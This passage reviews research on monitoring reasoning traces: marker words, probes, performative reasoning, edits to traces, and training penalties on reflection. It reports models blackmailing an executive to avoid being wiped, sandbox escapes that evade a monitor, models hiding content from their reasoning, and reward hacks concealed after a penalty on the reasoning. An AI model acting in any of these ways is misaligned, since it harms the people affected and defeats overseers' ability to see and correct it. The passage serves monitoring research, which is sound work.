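"Therefore" may have an additional problem because it tends to come near a conclusion. A trace that runs out of space before reaching one would contain fewer uses of the word and would also count as wrong.

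Comparing attempts at the same problem removes the effect of difficulty, and one of Hwang and colleagues' experiments comes close to doing this. They sampled 32 responses from each model to each AIME 2024 problem. They scored each response by taking the probabilities of words that go with right answers and subtracting those of words that go with wrong answers. They then dropped the 20% of responses with the lowest scores and combined the rest into one answer. Compared with an ordinary majority vote, this method solved two more problems out of 30 for QwQ-32B, one more for s1.1-32B and no more for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Perhaps the words carry a little information beyond difficulty, but gains this small could easily be due to chance.

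Hwang and colleagues also asked the models to rate their own confidence, and report a correlation of 0.99 between that rating and the same score in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Their correlations and significance levels are consistent with only five or six data points per model, so they probably compared averages for confidence classes rather than individual traces. Averaging removes most of the variation between traces, so someone reading a single trace should expect a much weaker relationship.

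### Changes in what the model believes

A marker might also show that the model is changing its mind. To test this, researchers need some way of tracking which answer the model favours while it is still writing. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three methods on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI:

- An attention probe is a small classifier that reads the hidden states at all positions so far and predicts which answer the model will finally give.
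- Forced answering, also used for *Thought Anchors*, makes the model choose an option at once.
- A text monitor, in this case Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the partial trace and names the answer that the model seems to have settled on, if there is one.

All three try to predict the model's own final answer, whether or not it is right. The four-option multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and from GPQA-Diamond.

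In its simplest form, an attention probe learns a vector $u$ that decides how much weight each position gets:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(u \cdot h_i)}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(u \cdot h_j)}, \qquad \bar h_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_i h_i$$

A linear classifier then predicts the answer from the weighted average $\bar h_t$. The probe can therefore use information from a few important positions anywhere in the trace.

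On DeepSeek-R1's responses to MMLU-Redux, the attention probe predicted the final answer 88% of the time, averaged over all points in the trace. A linear probe that read only the current position was right 32% of the time, barely better than the 28% expected by chance. Boppana and colleagues infer that the model doesn't hold its answer in a readable form at every token.

A monitor therefore can't expect to read the model's current answer from the hidden state at an arbitrary position. Marker positions could still be an exception, because the linear probe used the same weights everywhere and its score is an average over all positions. To find out, researchers could train and test one probe only on the states at "Wait" and another only on the states at full stops, then compare their scores.

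### Reasoning after the answer is settled

On MMLU-Redux, the attention probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the first step, long before the text monitor could identify an answer. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, because the model continues to write as if it were still deciding. On one question about the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident from the start, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

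On GPQA-Diamond, by contrast, all three methods started at low accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 and improved together as the trace went on. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rose along the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the two rates differed by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, they differed by 0.435 and 0.227, so the gap was smaller on the harder questions but still substantial.

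Part of the delay comes from the monitor's prompt, which instructed Gemini to give no answer when the text was unclear and to prefer caution to guessing too early. A less cautious monitor would have identified some answers sooner. The prompt also listed "therefore" among the signs that a model favours an answer, so the monitor's judgement relied partly on markers.

Boppana and colleagues had the same monitor label steps where the model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered something, which they call inflections. They split the responses into those where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout and all others. The table shows what share of steps were inflections on MMLU-Redux.

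| Model | Responses with steady high confidence | Inflections in those responses | Inflections in other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 215 of 522 | 2.0% of steps | 4.5% of steps |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 124 of 514 | 5.3% of steps | 9.6% of steps |

Inflections were about half as common when the model was confident throughout. Boppana and colleagues conclude that inflections usually reflect real uncertainty, and they claim in their abstract that inflections appear almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in belief. The table doesn't support that stronger claim. Together with the overall inflection rates, 3.8% and 8.9% of steps, it implies that about 15% of DeepSeek-R1's inflections and 10% of GPT-OSS's came in responses with steady high confidence. In some of the other responses, confidence rose from a lower starting point without any sudden shift.

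Difficulty may again explain part of the pattern, since a model will be less confident and more likely to reconsider on questions it finds hard. The monitor's labels also depend on the markers, because its prompt gave "Wait,", "Actually," and "Hmm" as examples of what to look for. It may have labelled some uses of these words as inflections when they changed nothing in the reasoning, and missed revisions that didn't include them.

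Better evidence that confidence affects markers comes from experiments that changed the hidden states directly. Pushing a model towards confidence made it less likely to backtrack. Someone monitoring the reasoning would like to know whether a particular "Wait" coincides with a change of mind.

Boppana and colleagues looked for places where the probe's confidence in the leading answer changed by 20% from one step to the next, then checked whether an inflection appeared within ten steps. On MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations in DeepSeek-R1's responses were about twice as common after such a shift as in windows without one. In GPT-OSS's responses, they appeared in 59% of windows after a shift and 35% of windows without one. But on GPQA-Diamond, the pattern disappeared for DeepSeek-R1 and reversed for GPT-OSS.

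The results were also unclear on whether inflections come before shifts in belief. In DeepSeek-R1, an inflection did little to predict a later shift, whereas in GPT-OSS inflections seemed to come before shifts. The results varied considerably with the window length and the minimum size of shift counted.

In some individual traces, the text and the probe do change together. On a question about the output of a Python command, DeepSeek-R1 first favoured the answer for Python 2. At step 38 it wrote that the question specified Python 3, and the probe's reading changed at about the same time. A written realisation can therefore match a change in the model's internal state, but the results are inconsistent, so a monitor can't assume that any particular marker does.

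### Stopping when the probe is confident

A system can also use an attention probe to end a trace early, taking the probe's prediction as the answer once its confidence passes a chosen threshold. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, a threshold of 95% saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved 50% and also kept 97%. The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% and 30%, respectively, at similar accuracy, so the exact amounts are uncertain. Keeping 97% of the accuracy means that a model that was right 90% of the time would now be right about 87% of the time.

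If a monitor has access to hidden states, a probe will probably show whether the model has settled on an answer more reliably than markers do. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence closely matched how often it was right, even on GPQA-Diamond, although it was trained only on MMLU-Redux. The GPT-OSS probe was overconfident on GPQA-Diamond, so probes need checking on each model and task too. Probes also need a set of possible answers to predict. That is simple when a question has four options, but a probe for open-ended work would need a different target.

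### How readable reasoning is now

Boppana and colleagues could predict larger models' answers on MMLU-Redux earlier, although models between 7 and 32 billion parameters differed little. This suggests that more capable models will more often reach an answer before they write out their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI's summary of its pre-release tests of models, similarly reports that several properties that monitors depend on are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that summary, adds that some of these changes came faster than AISI had expected.

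凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the tests, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the tested models was about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

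Both abilities make missing markers weaker evidence about a model's reasoning. If a model can do much of the work without writing it down, it can presumably also make and correct errors without writing "wait". Smaller models can already check their work without the usual markers. And if a model can leave out content on request, a trace that expresses no doubts may reflect its instructions more than its confidence.

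In another AISI test, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that limit what a model can do. The monitor saw only their actions, not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The result shows why reading the reasoning as well as the actions could help, but a monitor would need to read the plan itself. The experiments on "wait" described above used questions with checkable answers, so they provide no evidence that the word signals an escape attempt.

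OpenAI's view of its models' control over their reasoning has changed within a year. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* called the models' lack of control reassuring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning at will has trouble hiding things there. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. It also reported that better text prediction during pretraining and some changes in architecture improved reasoning without written steps. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

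They also call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, and independent evidence supports that caution. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models on six monitoring tests, such as whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that a hint had influenced the answer. The link between a model's control over its reasoning and its monitorability was stronger for some kinds of control and some tests than for others, so a model that can leave out a word on request won't necessarily hide what matters to a monitor.

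The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. This stage improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had become less readable through earlier training. The reward depends on what the reasoning reveals as a whole and doesn't require any particular marker.

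### Calibrating a marker count

A count of markers means little unless the monitor knows how often the model normally writes them. In Kou and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, QwQ-32B wrote "wait" 4.42 times per 1,000 tokens and answered 89.6% of the problems correctly, while Qwen3.8-27B wrote it 0.91 times and answered 96.4% correctly. A monitor that flagged every trace with more than two "waits" per 1,000 tokens would probably flag most of QwQ's correct traces and few of Qwen3.8's wrong ones. The rates differ partly because models mostly pick up the word from training text, and these two learned from different data.

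A single "wait" can also mean different things in models with similar backgrounds. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and s1.1-32B share a base model, and both learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, but the first learned from about 800,000 examples and the second from about 1,000. Hwang and colleagues looked at uses of "wait" that came before the largest rise in the probability of the right answer. These were about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80% in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B as in s1.1-32B, though s1.1-32B wrote about one and a half times as many of them.

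Kou and colleagues recommend measuring what a marker means on the exact version of the model that the monitor will read. Their injected-error test requires only sampled text, not access to hidden states. Someone setting up a monitor could proceed as follows:

1. Collect correct partial solutions from the kind of task the model will do, and plant one error in a copy of each.
2. Have the model continue both versions with the sampling settings it will use in practice.
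3. Measure the hit rate and false-alarm rate for each marker.
4. Estimate how often the model makes errors on such tasks, and use the formula above to work out how likely an error is after a marker.
5. Repeat the test after any further training.

Nobody has yet shown that a monitor calibrated in this way performs better. Kou and colleagues predicted that monitors which take "wait" at face value would lose precision as reinforcement learning continued, but didn't run the comparison. Their error test doesn't settle the question, because hits and false alarms both rose.

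With calibration, marker counts could reasonably help a monitor decide which traces to examine more closely, especially among several attempts at the same problem by the same model. Counting markers takes little compute, and the counts would be one signal among others. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that starts with activation probes and adds a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and human responders. A lack of markers doesn't show that a trace is free of errors. Marker counts also don't show whether a check succeeded, so the monitor has to read what the model wrote after the marker to find out.

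Using another language model to do this reading avoids some of the problems with counting words, but that model also needs calibration. Kou and colleagues had a panel of experts label 60 sentences, some from before the RL-Zero run and some from late in it, without knowing which were which. After weighting, the experts' labels showed the share of sentences that revised something rising from 1.3% to 15.9%. One language model's labels for the same sentences showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it labeled far too many of the base model's sentences as revisions. A second language model's labels showed a rise from 1.5% to 12.9%, close to the experts' result. Sixty sentences are too few to establish the true rates, but they are enough to show that labels from two language models can differ on whether a model is revising its work more or less often.

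## Editing reasoning text and training models to write fewer markers

Someone who finds a useless or harmful passage in a reasoning trace can edit the text and let the model continue from the new version. They can also leave the text alone and delete the keys and values that later positions would attend to. To stop the model from writing such passages in future, a developer can retrain it.

Each of these methods affects a monitor differently. After a text edit, the model continues from the same words that the monitor reads. After a memory edit, the monitor still sees passages that the model can no longer attend to. After retraining, the trace doesn't show what the model would have written before.

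### Inserted sentences and the model's own sentences

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested edits to a model's reasoning in a scenario where it works as a company's email assistant. The model learns that Kyle, an executive, is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing him or exposing the affair. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this by expressing doubt, raising ethical concerns or suggesting a pause, such as "Wait, let me think about this more carefully."

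Some of these sentences were handwritten, and others came from another model's traces or from the same model's traces in a different context. The model probably would not have written any of them at the point of the edit. For comparison, the researchers had the model generate many candidates at that point and kept those with the intended meaning.

Sentences from the first three sources had almost no effect on how often the model chose blackmail or exposure. The resampled sentences had larger effects and eliminated the behaviour for some targets. The table shows what happened immediately after each insertion, in the blackmail scenario and on MATH problems. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept to its plan.

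| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | MATH: no effect | MATH: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones but barely changed the outcome. A change of plan may be brief or go in the wrong direction. In one case, the researchers inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?" after the model noted that only Kyle could start the wipe. The model then considered telling others about Kyle's behaviour so that they would remove him.

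On MATH problems the pattern reversed, and the model ignored handwritten sentences least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. I am cautious about this reversal because the resampled sentences also had the highest average effect, 3.84 on a scale from 0 to 5. If the 32.3% with no effect had scored zero, the average couldn't have exceeded 3.39, so the scale and the categories must measure different things.

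The resampled sentences may also work better because they are more specific. "However, that's speculative" responds to a particular idea in the trace, whereas "But I'm not sure" could appear anywhere. So if adding a handwritten doubt has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the model's own doubts don't matter.

### When a deleted objection comes back

Deleting an objection from a reasoning trace leaves the text that prompted it. Suppose a model writes "5 digits would be 5×4=20 bits. Wait, that is wrong," and an editor deletes the second sentence and lets the model continue. The mistaken calculation is still there, so the model may write another objection, such as "Hmm, what about the leading zero?"

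Suppose the model has a 20% chance of raising the objection in each of the next ten sentences, if it hasn't done so already. The chance that the objection returns is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

Suppose also that the model reaches the right answer 90% of the time if it raises the objection and 10% of the time if it never does. After the deletion, its chance of a right answer is

$$0.89 \times 0.9 + 0.11 \times 0.1 \approx 81\%$$

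The deletion seems to cause a drop of only 9 percentage points, but keeping the objection out of the whole trace would cause a drop of 80. Someone who made only a single deletion would conclude that the objection hardly mattered.

Macar and colleagues measure this persistence, which they call resilience, by repeating the deletion:

1. Remove a sentence and have the model write a new continuation.
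2. Find the sentence in the continuation that is closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is close enough, remove that sentence too and continue from there. Otherwise stop.

The resilience score is the number of rounds the idea survives. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove and lasted about one to four rounds. Planning statements lasted longer. The researchers don't report the percentage of deletions after which an idea returned.

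They then measured importance using only continuations in which the idea never came back. Self-preservation statements had almost no effect on the final decision, while plans had a larger effect. The result for plans is partly true by definition, because a trace with no sentence resembling "send Kyle an email threatening to expose his affair" is unlikely to end with that email. The result for self-preservation is more informative, because a model could easily blackmail someone without stating that it wants to survive.

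A bias can also persist after an editor removes its source. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. They chose 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it, then copied the beginning of each into a prompt without the hint. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. They conclude that the hint influences many small decisions, so there may be no single sentence an editor could delete to remove the bias.

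That conclusion needs another comparison because the researchers selected traces that ended in the hinted answer, and copying more of any such trace would tend to lead the model to that answer. Comparing these with traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would show whether the gradual rise is specific to hints.

They also found that "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces with a hint. They don't report whether those traces were shorter, and shorter traces could explain some of the difference. But if the hint makes the model less likely to reconsider, a trace with few uses of "Wait" may look confident because of something the monitor can't see.

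Deleting a conclusion may have little effect for the opposite reason, that the decision is already settled. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates. Traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection 99% of the time, but resampling showed that the sentence itself had a tiny effect. By contrast, "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of an interview by 7.5 percentage points for one CV, because it restated that the decision was only about an interview, not a job offer.

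### Dropping chunks from memory

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Think Clearly*, edit the model's memory to remove distractions. They divide a trace into chunks wherever one of 32 words or phrases appears, including "Wait", "Hmm", "So" and "Therefore". They use these markers only as boundaries and don't assume that the markers hold information.

Every 200 tokens (100 for the Llama model), the program temporarily adds a prompt that begins "Time is up" and asks for a one-sentence summary. The prompt ends with the tag that closes the reasoning. Without letting the model write the summary, the program records how much attention the tag gives to each earlier token. For chunk $r$ in layer $\ell$, the score is

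$$c_r^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{H\,|r|}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{t \in r} \alpha_{\text{end},t}^{(\ell,h)}$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads, $|r|$ is the number of tokens in the chunk, and $\alpha_{\text{end},t}^{(\ell,h)}$ is the attention that the tag gives to token $t$ in head $h$. The program deletes keys and values from the lowest-scoring chunk first, then moves to the next-lowest until it has deleted a fixed number of tokens. If the limit is 50 tokens and the two lowest chunks have 40 and 60, it deletes the whole first chunk and the ten least-attended tokens of the second. It then removes the added prompt, and the model continues.

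Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 57.9% to 63.4% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 52.6% to 55.9% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Average stored memory fell by only 3% and 1%, respectively, so the method mainly improved accuracy in this test.

Most of the Qwen model's gain came from AIME and AMC, where it answered each problem once. It solved three more of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, four more of the 30 on AIME 2025 and three more of the 40 on AMC 2023. Deleting random tokens also raised the AIME 2025 score by three problems, but it didn't change the AIME 2024 score.

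The output limit of 8,192 tokens may explain part of the gain. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* includes results, averaged over 16 answers per problem, for the same Qwen model with nothing deleted and a limit of about 16,000 tokens.

| Benchmark | 8,192 tokens, all kept | 8,192 tokens, chunks dropped | About 16,000 tokens, all kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 46.7% | 51.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 36.7% | 35.0% |
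| AMC 2023 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 87.5% |

Giving the model more space to finish improved accuracy about as much as dropping chunks did. The set-ups may differ in other ways, but dropping chunks might help mainly by letting the model reach an answer before it runs out of space. Choi and colleagues don't report how many responses finished.

Accuracy fell when memory was limited. On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 42.6% with everything kept, 40.2% with half the memory and 36.0% with a quarter. Other pruning methods did slightly worse at both limits. But 42.6% is far below the 80.2% that *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* reports for this model, so something else in the set-up must have lowered the score.

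Using the markers as boundaries seemed to help. The 7B model scored 46.7% on AIME 2024 and 82.5% on AMC 2023 with the full method, compared with 36.7% and 77.5% when the program ranked individual tokens without grouping them into chunks. The differences are again two or three problems, and the researchers didn't compare markers with simpler boundaries, such as paragraph breaks.

The main complication for a monitor is that the written trace no longer shows what the model can still read. If a model repeats a calculation from 1,000 tokens earlier, it may be checking the result, or it may be redoing the calculation because the program deleted the first one from the model's memory. The monitor would need a log of the deletions to distinguish the two cases.

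### Penalising reflection during training

Operators can switch off NoWait, confidence steering or early stopping when they want to see a model's ordinary reasoning, whereas training changes the model itself. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (February 2026) used reinforcement learning to make models write fewer reflection words, on the grounds that small models often repeat checks without correcting anything.

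The model writes 16 responses to each problem. For each response, the program counts the tokens, $L$, and the uses of 13 words and phrases, $R$, including "wait", "but", "check", "verify" and "hmm". A wrong answer earns nothing, and a right one earns

$$r = 1 - \alpha_1\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{R-\mu_R}{s_R}\right) - \alpha_2\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L-\mu_L}{s_L}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation among correct responses, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weight $\alpha_1$ is 0.05 for up to 40 reflection words, 0.10 for 41 to 80 and 0.15 above that. The two weights always add up to 0.2.

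Suppose correct responses contain 60 reflection words on average, with a standard deviation of 20. A correct response of average length earns 0.91 if it has 40 of these words and 0.84 if it has 100. Every correct response earns at least 0.8, so the model can't gain by giving up accuracy to use fewer of them.

The table shows accuracy before and after training for two distilled Qwen models.

| Benchmark | 1.5B | 7B |
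|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.5% → 87.3% | 87.3% → 89.3% |
| MATH-500 | 80.2% → 84.6% | 91.2% → 91.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 66.7% → 73.3% | 87.5% → 89.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 30.0% → 34.2% | 51.5% → 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 21.4% → 26.5% | 35.0% → 39.6% |
| Average change in accuracy | +5.8 points | +2.7 points |
| Average change in length | −53.1% | −35.0% |

The 7B model also improved slightly on MMLU, from 63.4% to 64.1%, and its responses were 41% shorter. On one MATH-500 problem, its response shrank from 9,713 tokens with 115 reflection words to 1,479 tokens with eight. Both responses gave the same answer. The shorter one still included "Wait, is that right?" and a final check.

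The researchers also removed each penalty in turn for the 1.5B model. With only the reflection penalty, accuracy rose by 5.6 points and length fell by 29.6%. With only a length penalty, accuracy rose by 1.4 points and length fell by 58.1%. Penalising reflection words therefore seems to harm accuracy less than penalising length alone.

But they don't report a run with neither penalty. Reinforcement learning on 40,000 mathematics problems could have raised accuracy without any penalty on reflection, so we can't credit all 5.6 points to writing fewer markers. The shorter responses are also more likely to finish within the token limit. Before training, the 1.5B model averaged more than 12,000 tokens on AIME, with a limit of about 16,000.

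The result also depends on the training algorithm. With GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, accuracy fell by 2.7 points and length by 65.2%. A likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all 16 answers are right, their rewards differ only because of the penalties, and the division makes these small differences affect training as much as the difference between right and wrong answers.

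The drop in marker words doesn't measure how much less the model checks its work, since models can check without those words. Penalizing a list of markers could permanently train a model to check its work without them.

### Google's accidental penalty

Training can also change what a model admits in its reasoning. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google describes a training run that accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

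Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. The training run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

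If we assume that the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as those features, the change looks like this for every 100 hacks at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Hacking-related words fell by 61% while unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, so someone counting those words would have seen a large improvement as the problem got worse. The number of hacks the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, so it may have discussed them more briefly or in different words. A monitor that read the whole trace could still have found most of them.

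In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the model's reasoning, hacking-related language stayed about as frequent throughout. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline, although the comparison involves only two runs.

### Penalties on style and penalties on admissions

The penalty in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* applies to reflection words such as "wait", so it wouldn't directly discourage a model from admitting to cheating in a sentence like "I'll return the expected output for each test", which contains none. The study measured accuracy, length and word counts, but didn't test whether a monitor could still find errors or shortcuts. Any claim that the penalty affects monitoring is therefore an inference from Google's result.

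However, some useful admissions contain the penalised words, such as "But this only passes because I hard-coded the output" and "Let me check whether I'm allowed to do this". If an automated test accepts the hard-coded output as correct, a response that just takes the shortcut gets a slightly higher reward than one that takes it and expresses doubt. Over many updates, the model could learn to leave out the doubt and keep the shortcut. Penalising length adds to this pressure, since explaining a shortcut makes the response longer.

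The effect would probably be weaker than in Google's run, because the penalty doesn't target admissions and a model can avoid it by rephrasing them. A monitor that counts markers would miss the rephrased admissions, but one that reads for meaning might still catch them.

To test directly whether penalizing markers hides shortcuts, researchers could train three copies of a model on tasks where shortcuts are possible. One copy would get a penalty on markers, one would get a length penalty that shortens traces by the same amount, and one would get neither. Researchers would identify shortcuts from the solutions, then measure what share of them appeared in each copy's reasoning. If the marker penalty hides shortcuts for reasons other than length, that share would be smaller with the marker penalty than with the length penalty.
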